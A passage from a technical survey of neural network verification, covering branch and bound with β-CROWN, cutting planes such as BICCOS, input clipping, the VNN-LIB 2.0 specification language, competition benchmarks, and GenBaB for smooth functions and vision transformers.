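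The averages understate the GPU's effect because a few unsolved properties dominate them. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the three timeouts on the Base network contribute 108 seconds of the 118-second average. For the properties that β-CROWN solved, the average was about 11 seconds on the GPU and 110 on one core. The Deep network offers the cleanest comparison because the verifier visited an average of 41 subproblems on both kinds of hardware. The GPU was eight times as fast on that network.

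The extra speed helped little with the hardest properties. On the Base network, the GPU handled about 56 times as many subproblems per second as a single core, but the number of timeouts fell only from four to three. A full search tree doubles in size with every level, so handling 56 times as many subproblems lets the search go fewer than six levels deeper.

In β-CROWN, tuning the multipliers (β) contributed more than tuning the slopes (α). Wang and colleagues tested six combinations, with α, β and joint optimisation switched on or off. The full method was the fastest on the Base and Wide networks, and no combination took more than twice as long. On the Deep network, which is easy to verify, the verifier was slightly faster without joint optimisation.

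### Stopping early against semidefinite programming

A branch and bound search that stops early still yields a sound bound on the margin, which is the lowest bound among the subproblems. Branch and bound can therefore compete with incomplete verifiers that solve one tight relaxation. Semidefinite relaxations are among the tightest. They also constrain products of pairs of neuron values, so the number of variables grows with the square of the number of neurons. SDP-FO, a GPU verifier of this kind from 2020, takes two to three hours per rival class, or more than 20 hours per image.

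Wang and colleagues compared the methods on seven networks trained against attacks, with a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The table shows verified accuracy for four of these networks. The last column gives the share of images on which a PGD attack failed, which is an upper limit on verified accuracy.

| Network | Tuned slopes, no splits | SDP-FO | Splits without β | Splits with β | Upper limit |
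|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 14.0% | 43.4% | 66.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 36.0% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 32.8% | 38.5% | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 25.0% | 39.6% | 33.0% | 41.5% | 53.0% |

β-CROWN took an average of 6 to 50 seconds per image and had a higher verified accuracy than SDP-FO on all seven networks. The smallest lead, 1.9 percentage points on CNN-A-Mix, may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues copied SDP-FO's figures from its own paper, and a value such as 43.4% cannot come from their sample of 200 images. A direct comparison of bounds is more convincing. On two of the networks, they computed bounds for 100 random images with both methods, and β-CROWN's was tighter every time. It took three minutes per bound, while SDP-FO took 178 on average.

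The two columns with splits come from the same code, with β switched off in one, so comparing them isolates the effect of the multipliers. Across the seven networks, β added between 0 and 8.5 percentage points. On CNN-A-Mix, this gain moved the result from below SDP-FO's to above it.

### The α,β-CROWN tool

Wang and colleagues built their competition entry, α,β-CROWN, on the code from these experiments, and it won VNN-COMP in 2021. The α in its name refers to the tuned slopes and the β to the multipliers. It searches with the batched loop above and chooses splits with either BaBSR's score or filtered smart branching. In the experiments, a 200-step PGD attack first removed the images for which it found a counterexample, so that the verifier spent no time trying to prove properties already known to be false.

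Wang and colleagues still used the older solvers for small fully connected MNIST networks. They spent 80% of the time budget computing intermediate-layer bounds with mixed-integer programming on 16 CPU threads, before starting the search on the GPU. The tighter bounds were worth the time on networks with a few hundred to 1,600 neurons, but the approach did not scale to larger ones.

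## Tightening the bounds with cutting planes and joint constraints

β-CROWN is fast because its bounds are cheap, so it can visit hundreds of thousands of subproblems. A verifier can also spend more time on each bound so that it needs fewer subproblems. Better slopes and multipliers only go so far, because the triangle treats every ReLU on its own. Going further takes constraints that link several neurons or that the verifier learns during the search.

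### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give a tighter bound than the linear program with triangles, when the bounds l and u also come from such linear programs. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to interval arithmetic, zonotopes, CROWN, and Wong and Kolter's dual bound. It also applies to methods that start from the dual of the exact problem, because the best value of that dual is the same. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses looser l and u, but it can't exceed this limit either.

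The two-neuron network from the earlier sections, for example, has the margin 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). Its pre-activation bounds are exact, so its triangles are as small as they can be, but the linear program still gives a lower bound of −0.5, while the true minimum is 0.5.

The triangle relaxation can lose a lot of accuracy on trained networks. Salman and colleagues tested an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, so its intermediate-layer bounds are exact and only the triangle relaxation loses accuracy. At a radius of 0.1, the linear programs proved robustness for 39.86% of the test images, while the MILP verifier proved it for 69.19%.

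In a second experiment, they compared the largest radius they could prove safe with the smallest at which PGD found a counterexample. PGD's radius was 1.5 to 5 times as large for MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times as large for CIFAR-10 networks. Untrained networks gave similar results. They used only ten images from each dataset. Some of the gap may come from counterexamples that PGD missed.

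The barrier does not apply to verifiers that split, and Salman and colleagues suggested combining relaxations with branch and bound. It also matters less for networks trained to have tight bounds, and it does not limit relaxations that use more information than one neuron's pre-activation.

### Relaxing more than one ReLU at a time

One such relaxation still handles a single ReLU but uses its individual inputs instead of only their weighted sum. In the two-neuron network, let h1 and h2 be the two ReLU outputs. Since x1 is at most 1, h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, and this bound is exact. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* develops two verification algorithms from inequalities of this kind, and the faster one proved robustness in more cases than the best possible method that uses only the triangle relaxation. A neuron with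 many inputs can have exponentially many of these inequalities, so a verifier has to select a few.

Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several ReLUs jointly. The pre-activations z1 and z2 in the example can only take values in a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). At these corners, h1 + h2 equals 2, 2, 0 and 0. The lowest linear upper bound that fits all four is

h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2.

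The two triangles alone only give the bound 2 + (z1 + z2)/2. With the joint constraint, the margin is at least 1.5 − x1, whose minimum is again 0.5. This improvement depends on knowing that z1 and z2 lie in the diamond. If they could vary independently between −2 and 2, both outputs could reach 2 at once, and no joint constraint would improve on the triangles.

PRIMA (Müller and colleagues, 2022) approximates such joint constraints for groups of neurons. MN-BaB, from the same year, uses multi-neuron constraints within branch and bound. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) collects results for both. The table shows verified accuracy and average time per image on four networks from the previous section. The tuned-slopes column repeats the earlier results by Wang and colleagues.

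| Network | Tuned slopes, no splits | PRIMA | MN-BaB | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 14.0% | 44.5%, 136 s | – | 71.0%, 3.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 36.0% | 41.5%, 4.8 s | 42.5%, 68 s | 45.5%, 5.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 25.0% | 37.5%, 34 s | 35.0%, 140 s | 42.5%, 4.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 38.0%, 344 s | – | 47.5%, 6.4 s |

Without splits, PRIMA proved robustness in far more cases than tuned slopes did, so joint constraints get past the barrier. But β-CROWN, using only triangle relaxations and many splits, proved robustness in more cases than PRIMA on all four networks. It also did better than MN-BaB, even though its time limit was 200 seconds and MN-BaB's was 600. The running times are harder to compare because the PRIMA and MN-BaB results come from older papers.

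### What joint relaxations can express

The tightest joint relaxation of the entire network would give the exact minimum, but computing it is as hard as the verification problem itself. Practical methods therefore relax small parts of the network, and theorists have studied how much this loosens the bounds.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions have a ReLU network that a given relaxation can analyse exactly. For functions of one input, the triangle relaxation covers every convex piecewise linear function, such as 0.25 + |x| from the previous section. Multi-neuron relaxations cover all piecewise linear functions of one input, even with single-layer networks.

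Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) showed in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that multi-neuron relaxations, like single-neuron ones, are incomplete for general networks. Adding a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU neurons to the network makes them complete, though this doesn't work for single-neuron relaxations. Dividing the input region into convex pieces also makes them complete, and requires fewer pieces than single-neuron relaxations need. Joint constraints can thus reduce the number of splits, but they can't replace splitting without changes to the network.

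### Using any linear cut in bound propagation

A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that tightens a relaxation. GCP-CROWN, which Zhang, Wang and others introduced in 2022, lets a verifier use any such constraint without a linear programming solver. A cut may involve the pre-activations z, the outputs h and the binary variables a of the MILP encoding, where a = 1 means the neuron is active. Bound propagation relaxes a to any value between 0 and 1.

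GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier γ ≥ 0, which works like the β of a split. In the two-neuron network, with the joint constraint from above as the cut, it minimises

2.5 − h1 − h2 + γ·(h1 + h2 − 1 − (z1 + z2)/2).

The expression in brackets is never positive for real inputs, so adding it cannot raise the minimum above its true value. For γ between 0 and 1, the backward pass gives a bound of −0.5 + γ. Gradient ascent on γ can therefore raise the bound from −0.5 to 0.5 without a split.

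The verifier still has to find useful cuts. GCP-CROWN takes them from a MILP solver, which generates cuts for its own search. Zhou and colleagues report that this raised the number of proofs from 20 to 25 on OVAL, a competition benchmark with 30 instances. Running the solver and collecting its cuts adds a few seconds per instance.

This source of cuts fails on large networks. Zhou and colleagues tried it on classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, image datasets with 100 and 200 classes. Some of these networks have more than 30 million parameters. The solver could not finish the first linear program within 200 seconds, so it returned no cuts.

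### Learning cuts from proved subproblems

Zhou and colleagues' own method, BICCOS, gets its cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. Any counterexample must then differ from this pattern in at least one sign, so the verifier can add the cut

a1 + a2 − a3 ≤ 1.

The excluded pattern (1, 1, 0) gives 2 on the left, while the other seven patterns give at most 1. The cut also excludes fractional values from the relaxation, such as a1 = 0.9, a2 = 0.8 and a3 = 0.2, which give 1.5. In general, the sum of a over the neurons that are active in the excluded pattern minus the sum over the inactive ones must be at most the number of active neurons minus one.

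This cut can remove real inputs, which an ordinary cutting plane does not do. The verifier has already proved that the margin is positive for those inputs, so the cut loses no counterexamples. But the new bound holds only for the remaining inputs.

Used as it stands, the cut achieves nothing in the tree it came from. Any other open subproblem in that tree has the opposite sign for at least one of the three neurons, so it already satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten it. It keeps the neurons whose multipliers are positive and drops half of the rest, choosing those whose splits raised the bound least. Then it recomputes the bound. If the bound is still positive without neuron 1, for instance, the cut becomes

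a2 − a3 ≤ 0,

which means that neuron 2 can be active only if neuron 3 is. This excludes two of the eight patterns instead of one, and it can help in branches that have not split on either neuron.

Shorter paths lead to shorter cuts, so BICCOS searches level by level instead of depth-first. It also grows several shallow trees before the main search, because a cut from one tree can help in another. In the two-neuron network, a tree that splits on neuron 1 first verifies the half where that neuron is inactive, which gives the cut a1 ≥ 1. A second tree gives a2 ≥ 1 in the same way. With both cuts, the margin becomes 2.5 − 2·x1 and the bound is 0.5. In such a small example, this requires computing six bounds, one more than the single tree needed.

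The next table gives the share of instances proved and the average time for those that each method solved.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0%, 3.5 s | 70.5%, 7.3 s | 75.5%, 13 s | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%, 5.2 s | 48.5%, 4.8 s | 49.0%, 4.3 s | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5%, 4.8 s | 47.5%, 9.7 s | 48.5%, 10 s | 53.0% |
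| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5%, 6.4 s | 49.0%, 10 s | 54.5%, 18 s | 65.0% |
| OVAL | 66.7%, 23 s | 83.3%, 32 s | 86.7%, 60 s | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%, 15 s | 59.5%, 19 s | 62.5%, 13 s | 84.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5%, 29 s | 67.0%, 32 s | 70.0%, 14 s | 78.5% |

On the smaller networks, BICCOS can also use the MILP solver's cuts, which matter more than its own on OVAL. Without the solver's cuts, it proved only 22 of the 30 OVAL instances, fewer than GCP-CROWN. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the solver contributes nothing, so the gain of about three percentage points comes from BICCOS alone.

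The cuts can shrink the search considerably. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, the average number of subproblems fell from about 63,800 with β-CROWN to 28,600 with GCP-CROWN and 9,900 with BICCOS. On one other network, the average rose from about 1,600 to 10,100. Each average covers only the instances that the method proved, so a method that proves more hard instances can have a higher average.

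### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

SAT solvers have long learned from failed branches in a similar way. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University that came second in the 2025 competition, applies this technique to neural networks. Its developers describe it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* as an implementation of DPLL(T), the framework behind modern SMT solvers. As in Planet, one component chooses the signs of neurons and another checks a relaxation. NeuralSAT records each conflict as a clause.

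For the three neurons above, the clause is "neuron 1 is inactive, or neuron 2 is inactive, or neuron 3 is active". It rules out the same pattern as the cut a1 + a2 − a3 ≤ 1. The cut can tighten the bound before the verifier has split on any of these neurons, whereas the clause has an effect only once the search has fixed all but one of them to their states in the excluded pattern. The clause then forces the last neuron into the opposite state.

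Zhou and colleagues argue that clause learning also uses the bounds less when it shortens a conflict. They did not test this by switching clause learning on and off in the same verifier, and they point out that a verifier could turn learned clauses into cuts. Clauses also have a practical advantage because they add no multipliers to tune in the backward pass.

### Clipping the input region

Cuts tighten the final bound but usually leave the intermediate-layer bounds as they were before the first split. Recomputing these bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem in Zhou et al.'s example, a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, instead stores the linear bounds from the first pass and re-evaluates them on a smaller input region, which takes 0.3 seconds.

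The verifier gets the smaller region from linear constraints it already has. Both a split and the final linear bound on the margin restrict the inputs, as in the earlier two-neuron example. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all inputs satisfying a constraint. A simple formula gives each new side.

Complete clipping uses the constraint itself. Suppose a split requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0, and a later neuron has the lower bound x1 + 0.5·x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Relaxed clipping can't shrink the box, since each input can still take any value in its range, and the neuron's bound stays at −1.5. Complete clipping subtracts β(x1 + x2), as β-CROWN would, and minimises over the box:

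−|1 − β| − |0.5 − β|.

The highest value is −0.5. This function bends only at β = 0.5 and β = 1, where one of the coefficients becomes zero, so the verifier can find the best β by sorting these points instead of taking gradient steps. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou et al. measured 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, against 2.47 seconds for Gurobi with ten iterations and similar accuracy. When too many neurons are unstable, they apply complete clipping only to those with the highest BaBSR scores.

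Adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of proofs from 25 to 27 on OVAL, from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100 and from 138 to 144 on Tiny ImageNet. On the seven networks of the semidefinite programming comparison, it added at most one percentage point, which is less than the variation between papers. For CNN-B-Adv, Zhou et al. report 51.0% for BICCOS alone and 51.5% with clipping, while the BICCOS paper reports 54.5%.

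### When more splits are cheaper

A tighter bound saves time only if it reduces the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increases the time for each one. Zhou et al. tested clipping on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box: lsnc (stability of neural network controllers), ACAS Xu, and nn4sys (networks for computer systems). Dividing their total times by the number of subproblems gives a rough time per subproblem.

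| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Total time | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | none | 142.3 million | 115 s | 0.8 µs |
| | relaxed | 66.4 million | 98 s | 1.5 µs |
| | complete | 5.3 million | 84 s | 16 µs |
| ACAS Xu | none | 7.2 million | 281 s | 39 µs |
| | relaxed | 2.6 million | 150 s | 59 µs |
| | complete | 1.5 million | 169 s | 110 µs |
| nn4sys | none | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | 356 µs |
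| | relaxed | 2.3 million | 1,166 s | 507 µs |
| | complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 1,329 µs |

On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it removed 7% more subproblems than relaxed clipping but took 2.4 times as long, so splitting more was clearly faster. The comparison between the two kinds of clipping is more reliable, since the times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition and may reflect different hardware.

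In the 2025 competition report, α,β-CROWN's developers wrote that clipping can reduce both problem size and running time by over 50% on Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove stability. The running times on lsnc don't show a reduction this large, but those on a harder task, a model of a flying drone, do. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN found no proof in three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion. On a larger version of the task, only complete clipping finished.

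Cuts also tighten the bounds but take time to compute. In BICCOS, growing several trees takes about 2 to 10 seconds per instance, and shortening cuts adds 3 to 20 seconds on hard ones. Plain β-CROWN can finish an easy proof in that time. On the MNIST network, GCP-CROWN took twice as long as β-CROWN and verified slightly fewer instances. Tighter bounds help mainly on hard instances, where the search tree would otherwise keep doubling in size. The 27-fold reduction in tree size on lsnc is equivalent to removing nearly five levels from a full binary tree.

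## Properties and architectures that can be verified

Most of the examples so far concern the robustness of image classifiers built from ReLUs. Verifiers can also prove other properties that can be expressed as constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. Branch and bound also works on networks with smooth functions or products of variables, although it usually isn't complete on these networks.

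### Writing a property down

The yearly competition stores networks in ONNX, a standard file format, and properties in VNN-LIB, a language for constraints on inputs and outputs. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so the property holds if no input satisfies all the constraints in the file. The two-neuron network from the earlier sections should have a positive margin for all inputs between −1 and 1. The main part of its file looks like this:

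```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

X[0] and X[1] are the two inputs, and the last line requires a margin of zero or less. For a classifier with ten classes, that line would contain nine conditions joined by "or", one for each incorrect class that could score at least as high as the correct one.

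The example uses version 2.0 of the language, which *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted slightly different files. It also assumed a single network with one input and one output, each of which could contain many numbers. The table shows what a file can now declare.

| Declaration | Example of a use |
|---|---|
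| Two copies of the same network | monotonicity: raising an input never lowers the output |
| Two networks with the same structure but different weights | a compressed network gives nearly the same answers as the original |
| Several inputs or outputs | an image and data about it go in; an object's position and class scores come out |
| Values in a hidden layer | a condition on the internal code that an encoder produces |
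| The type of number | 32-bit floating point, or exact real numbers |

Monotonicity requires two copies because it compares two runs of the network. In the two-neuron network, raising x1 while keeping x2 fixed never raises the output. To state this, the file declares a second copy with input U and output V, limits U to the same box, and replaces the condition on the margin with

```
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
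(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (< Y[0] V[0]))
```

No pair of inputs satisfies these constraints. A verifier that bounds each copy separately cannot prove this, because both outputs range from 0.5 to 2.5. The verifier must also track how the two inputs are related. According to PyRAT's developers, its zonotopes preserve such relationships, which allowed the tool to handle the new properties.

Before version 2.0, researchers merged several networks into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that this prevents a verifier from sharing bounds between copies of a network, and that the merged file differs from the files used in practice.

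Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the new features, but Roy and colleagues say the arithmetic is the same as in version 1.0. Their grammar allows addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a constraint can contain the product of two variables but not a sine.

Any part of a property that the specification language cannot express has to be built into the network. One benchmark compares a neural controller for taxiing aircraft with a linear approximation of it, so the permitted output depends on the input. The network therefore has an added connection that copies its inputs to its output, so that a constraint can refer to both. Another benchmark places an image generator in front of a digit classifier. A box of generator inputs then represents a set of slanted digits that would be hard to describe pixel by pixel.

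In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track had a version 2.0 file. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track existed only in that version, including one with 50 monotonicity properties of ACAS Xu networks. When a tool did not support a construct, its developers used version 1.0 instead where they could.

### Predicting when an aircraft part will fail

Collins Aerospace contributed three convolutional ReLU networks that predict the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings taken at successive times. Airlines could use such predictions to service parts only when necessary. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, and the benchmark contains three kinds of property:

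- Robustness: the prediction changes little when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the prediction moves in the expected direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20% from a recorded reading.
- Prediction range: if the inputs lie in given ranges, the predicted lifetime lies in an expected range.

Verifying monotonicity here requires only one copy of the network, because the network's output is compared with its prediction for a single recorded reading, and that prediction is a fixed number.

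Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2026, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. This benchmark therefore no longer distinguishes between the leading verifiers. The robustness properties are probably easy because they allow at most 16 inputs to change. Verifying them reveals little about what would happen if every sensor reading were slightly wrong.

### Stability of a neural controller

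A controller repeatedly observes the state of a system, such as a drone's position and speed, and chooses an action. A robustness proof for one decision doesn't show that the drone will eventually settle at its target. To prove that it will, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step by an amount that depends on the current state, the system approaches the target.

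A controller that halves the distance to the target at every step takes a state x to x/2. With V(x) = |x|, which two ReLUs can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each step lowers V by |x|/2. This decrease is positive everywhere except at the target, so a verifier has to leave out a small region around it. For 0.1 < |x| < 1, the decrease is always more than 0.05.

The benchmark LSNC-ReLU applies this idea to a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, moving in two dimensions. Each of its 80 instances covers the states for which V lies between two randomly chosen values. A counterexample is a state from which V does not fall. The drone's physics involves sines and cosines, which the benchmark replaces with a small ReLU network that approximates them. A proof applies to the real drone only as far as this approximation is accurate.

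The network has just 275 parameters and six inputs, but this kind of property is hard to prove. The verifier has to cover a whole region of states instead of a tiny box around one input, so more neurons are likely to be unstable. The decrease in V also becomes very small near the target, so even a slightly loose bound there fails to prove it. The 22-hour proof for a drone model in the previous section was for a property of this kind.

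### Safety over the whole state space

A controller can be stable and still hit an obstacle on the way. The cersyve benchmark deals with such dangers through safety certificates, which are functions that mark some states as safe. A valid certificate meets two conditions:

1. Every state marked safe satisfies the safety constraint, for example that a vehicle is far enough from an obstacle.
2. From every state marked safe, the controller's next step leads to another state marked safe.

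Together, these conditions guarantee that a system starting in a marked state stays safe indefinitely, although the verifier checks only one step. The proof has to cover all marked states in a bounded state space. Each network file therefore includes the controller, the certificate, the safety constraint and a model of how the system moves.

The control tasks have two to six state variables, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck (the runner-up, from Stony Brook University) each settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. SuperSimple, which computes bounds without splitting, found all six counterexamples but no proofs. So on these small networks, the counterexamples were easy to find, but the proofs depended on more than a single bound.

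The benchmark includes two certificates for each task, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The even split between proofs and counterexamples is consistent with fine-tuning having repaired every certificate, but the totals alone don't establish this.

### Sentences as boxes

Words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the safeNLP benchmark verifies a classifier that works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts sentences. One of its datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other contains medical queries. A chatbot could use such a classifier to recognise when it must disclose that it is not human.

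The benchmark's developers generated variants of each sentence by changing characters, changing words or rephrasing it, aiming to keep its meaning. They converted all variants to embeddings of 30 numbers and took the smallest box that contained them. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

Such a box contains much more than the variants. If two variants have the embeddings (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3), the smallest box containing both also contains (0.6, 0.7), which may not correspond to any sentence. In 30 dimensions, a box has more than a billion corners. A counterexample may therefore be a point that no user could produce by typing. The box can also contain the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning, for which the required answer would be wrong.

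The box contains the embeddings of the variants that the developers generated, but another paraphrase of the same question may have an embedding outside the box, in which case the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that computes the embeddings.

The safeNLP classifiers are small, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and each of the 1,080 instances has a time limit of 20 seconds. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled at least 962 of them. This minimum follows from the totals that Ladner and colleagues report. The tool failed to settle 209 instances across the regular track, and 91 of those were in four other benchmarks, so at most 118 were in safeNLP.

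### Splitting on smooth functions and products

All the networks in these benchmarks use ReLUs, which a split at zero divides into two linear pieces. A smooth function stays curved however often the verifier splits it. For example, the closest parallel lines that enclose x² between −1 and 1 are the horizontal lines at 0 and 1. After a split at 0, each half fits between two lines that are 0.25 apart, and after another round of splits the lines are 0.0625 apart. Each halving divides the gap by four, but the gap never reaches zero.

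This is why branch and bound is usually incomplete on such networks. Fixing the signs of all unstable ReLUs makes the relaxation exact, but no number of splits makes it exact for a curve. As with cuts of the input box, enough splits can in principle prove any property whose true minimum margin is positive. If that margin is zero, the search may never end. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, PyRAT's developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks. Other piecewise linear steps, such as taking the maximum of several values, don't cause this loss of completeness.

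*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* introduces GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to many kinds of functions and is part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB divides the range of any value that enters a nonlinear step, instead of fixing the sign of a neuron. It splits the range [l, u] at a point p, so that one subproblem covers [l, p] and the other covers [p, u].

To choose the branching point p, GenBaB measures the area between the upper and lower lines in each half and looks for the p that makes the total smallest:

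∫ₗᵖ (upper line − lower line) dx + ∫ₚᵘ (upper line − lower line) dx.

For a ReLU with inputs between −1 and 3, the total is zero at p = 0, so the rule gives the usual split. The midpoint, p = 1, is worse because one half still contains the bend. For x², the midpoint is best.

Solving this minimisation for every split would take too long, so GenBaB solves it in advance for a grid of values of l and u and stores the results in a table. During the search, it looks up the closest entry, or uses the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, but this is needed only once per network.

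Products of two variables need bounds that depend on both. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, then

xy ≥ −x − y − 1 and xy ≥ x + y − 1,

because (x + 1)(y + 1) and (1 − x)(1 − y) are never negative. Any weighted average of the two right-hand sides is also a sound lower bound, so the verifier can tune the weight by gradient ascent, as it does with ReLU slopes. At x = y = 0, both bounds give −1, although the product is 0. Splitting the range of x at 0 reduces the largest such error from 1 to 0.5.

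One value can be an input to several nonlinear operations. In an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence while updating a memory, the memory value is an input to both a tanh function and a product. GenBaB splits the range of that value, which tightens both relaxations, and uses the sum of their areas to choose the split point p.

It also chooses which value to split in a new way. During the first bounding pass, it stores linear bounds on every candidate value in terms of the network's input. To estimate the effect of a split, it inserts these stored bounds directly instead of continuing the backward pass layer by layer. BaBSR's score is less precise because it drops the corresponding terms.

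The GenBaB paper tests these choices on four-layer CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 1/255. It excludes images that CROWN proved robust and those for which PGD found a counterexample. The table shows how many of the remaining images, out of 100 per network, each version proved robust within 300 seconds. GELU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU.

| Function and layer width | No splits | BaBSR-style score, midpoint | New score, midpoint | New score, chosen p |
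|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh, 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine, 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine, 500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU, 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU, 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

On the sigmoid, tanh and sine networks, most of the gain came from the new score, and the choice of p added only one to four proofs. On the wider GELU network, the new score alone did slightly worse than the old one, but better branching points made up the difference. All of these networks are small, and results fell sharply as the layers became wider.

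Splitting helped less on two LSTMs for CIFAR-10, where it raised the number of proofs from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14 out of 100. It made no difference on two of eight sigmoid and tanh networks for MNIST. GenBaB's developers suspect that the initial bounds for those two were too loose because the networks had not been trained for robustness.

### Power-flow predictions

The ml4acopf benchmark combines several of these functions. Its networks predict solutions to an optimisation problem from the power industry, AC optimal power flow, which determines how much electricity each generator should produce. The input is the demand across the grid. A prediction can violate physical or technical limits, so the benchmark covers four types of constraint:

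- The power entering each point of the grid equals the power leaving it.
- The flow on each transmission line stays within its limits.
- Each generator's output stays within its limits.
- Voltages stay within their limits.

The predicting part of the network uses only ReLUs. A second part uses sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids to compute how far the prediction violates the constraints. This computation is built into the network because VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions. The verifier must prove that the violation stays below a tolerance for all demands near a given one.

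On the 23 instances of the 2023 competition, PGD found one counterexample, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without any splits, α,β-CROWN proved 16. When it split only on ReLUs, it proved 18 with filtered smart branching and 21 with the new score. Allowing splits on the other functions as well added just one proof.

The benchmark's developers adjusted the tolerance and the size of the changes in demand until a simple PGD attack no longer found violations. The high share of proofs therefore doesn't show how often such predictors violate their constraints in general. The 2026 version has 69 instances on nine networks, with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters.

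### Vision transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than the networks above because they multiply values that all depend on the input. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In the attention step, it multiplies the lists of two patches to measure how relevant one is to the other. It then turns these relevance scores into weights with exponentials and a division, and uses the weights to average information from all patches. The verifier needs separate relaxations for the multiplications, the exponentials and the division.

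The competition's benchmark contains two vision transformers for CIFAR-10, which α,β-CROWN's developers made small on purpose. They have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters in total.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Training | against PGD attacks, at 2/255 | against PGD attacks, at 1/255, with a small penalty on interval bounds |
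| Accuracy on unchanged images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The developers also replaced layer normalisation, the usual way of rescaling values in a transformer, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity computed from the current input, which adds another nonlinear step. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed constants saved from training, so a verifier can treat it as linear.

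The task is to prove robustness at a radius of 1/255, which is one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image. Each network is tested on 100 images, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. The developers removed images for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts and images that a CROWN-like method could easily prove robust. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how many hard proofs a verifier can find. By the same calculation as for safeNLP, α,β-CROWN settled at least 82 of the 200 instances in 2026.

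The GenBaB experiments provide more detailed results for four related vision transformers, also at a radius of 1/255. The table gives the number of images proved robust. DeepT is a specialised transformer verifier that does not split. The last column shows how many images were left after the developers removed the easy and impossible ones.

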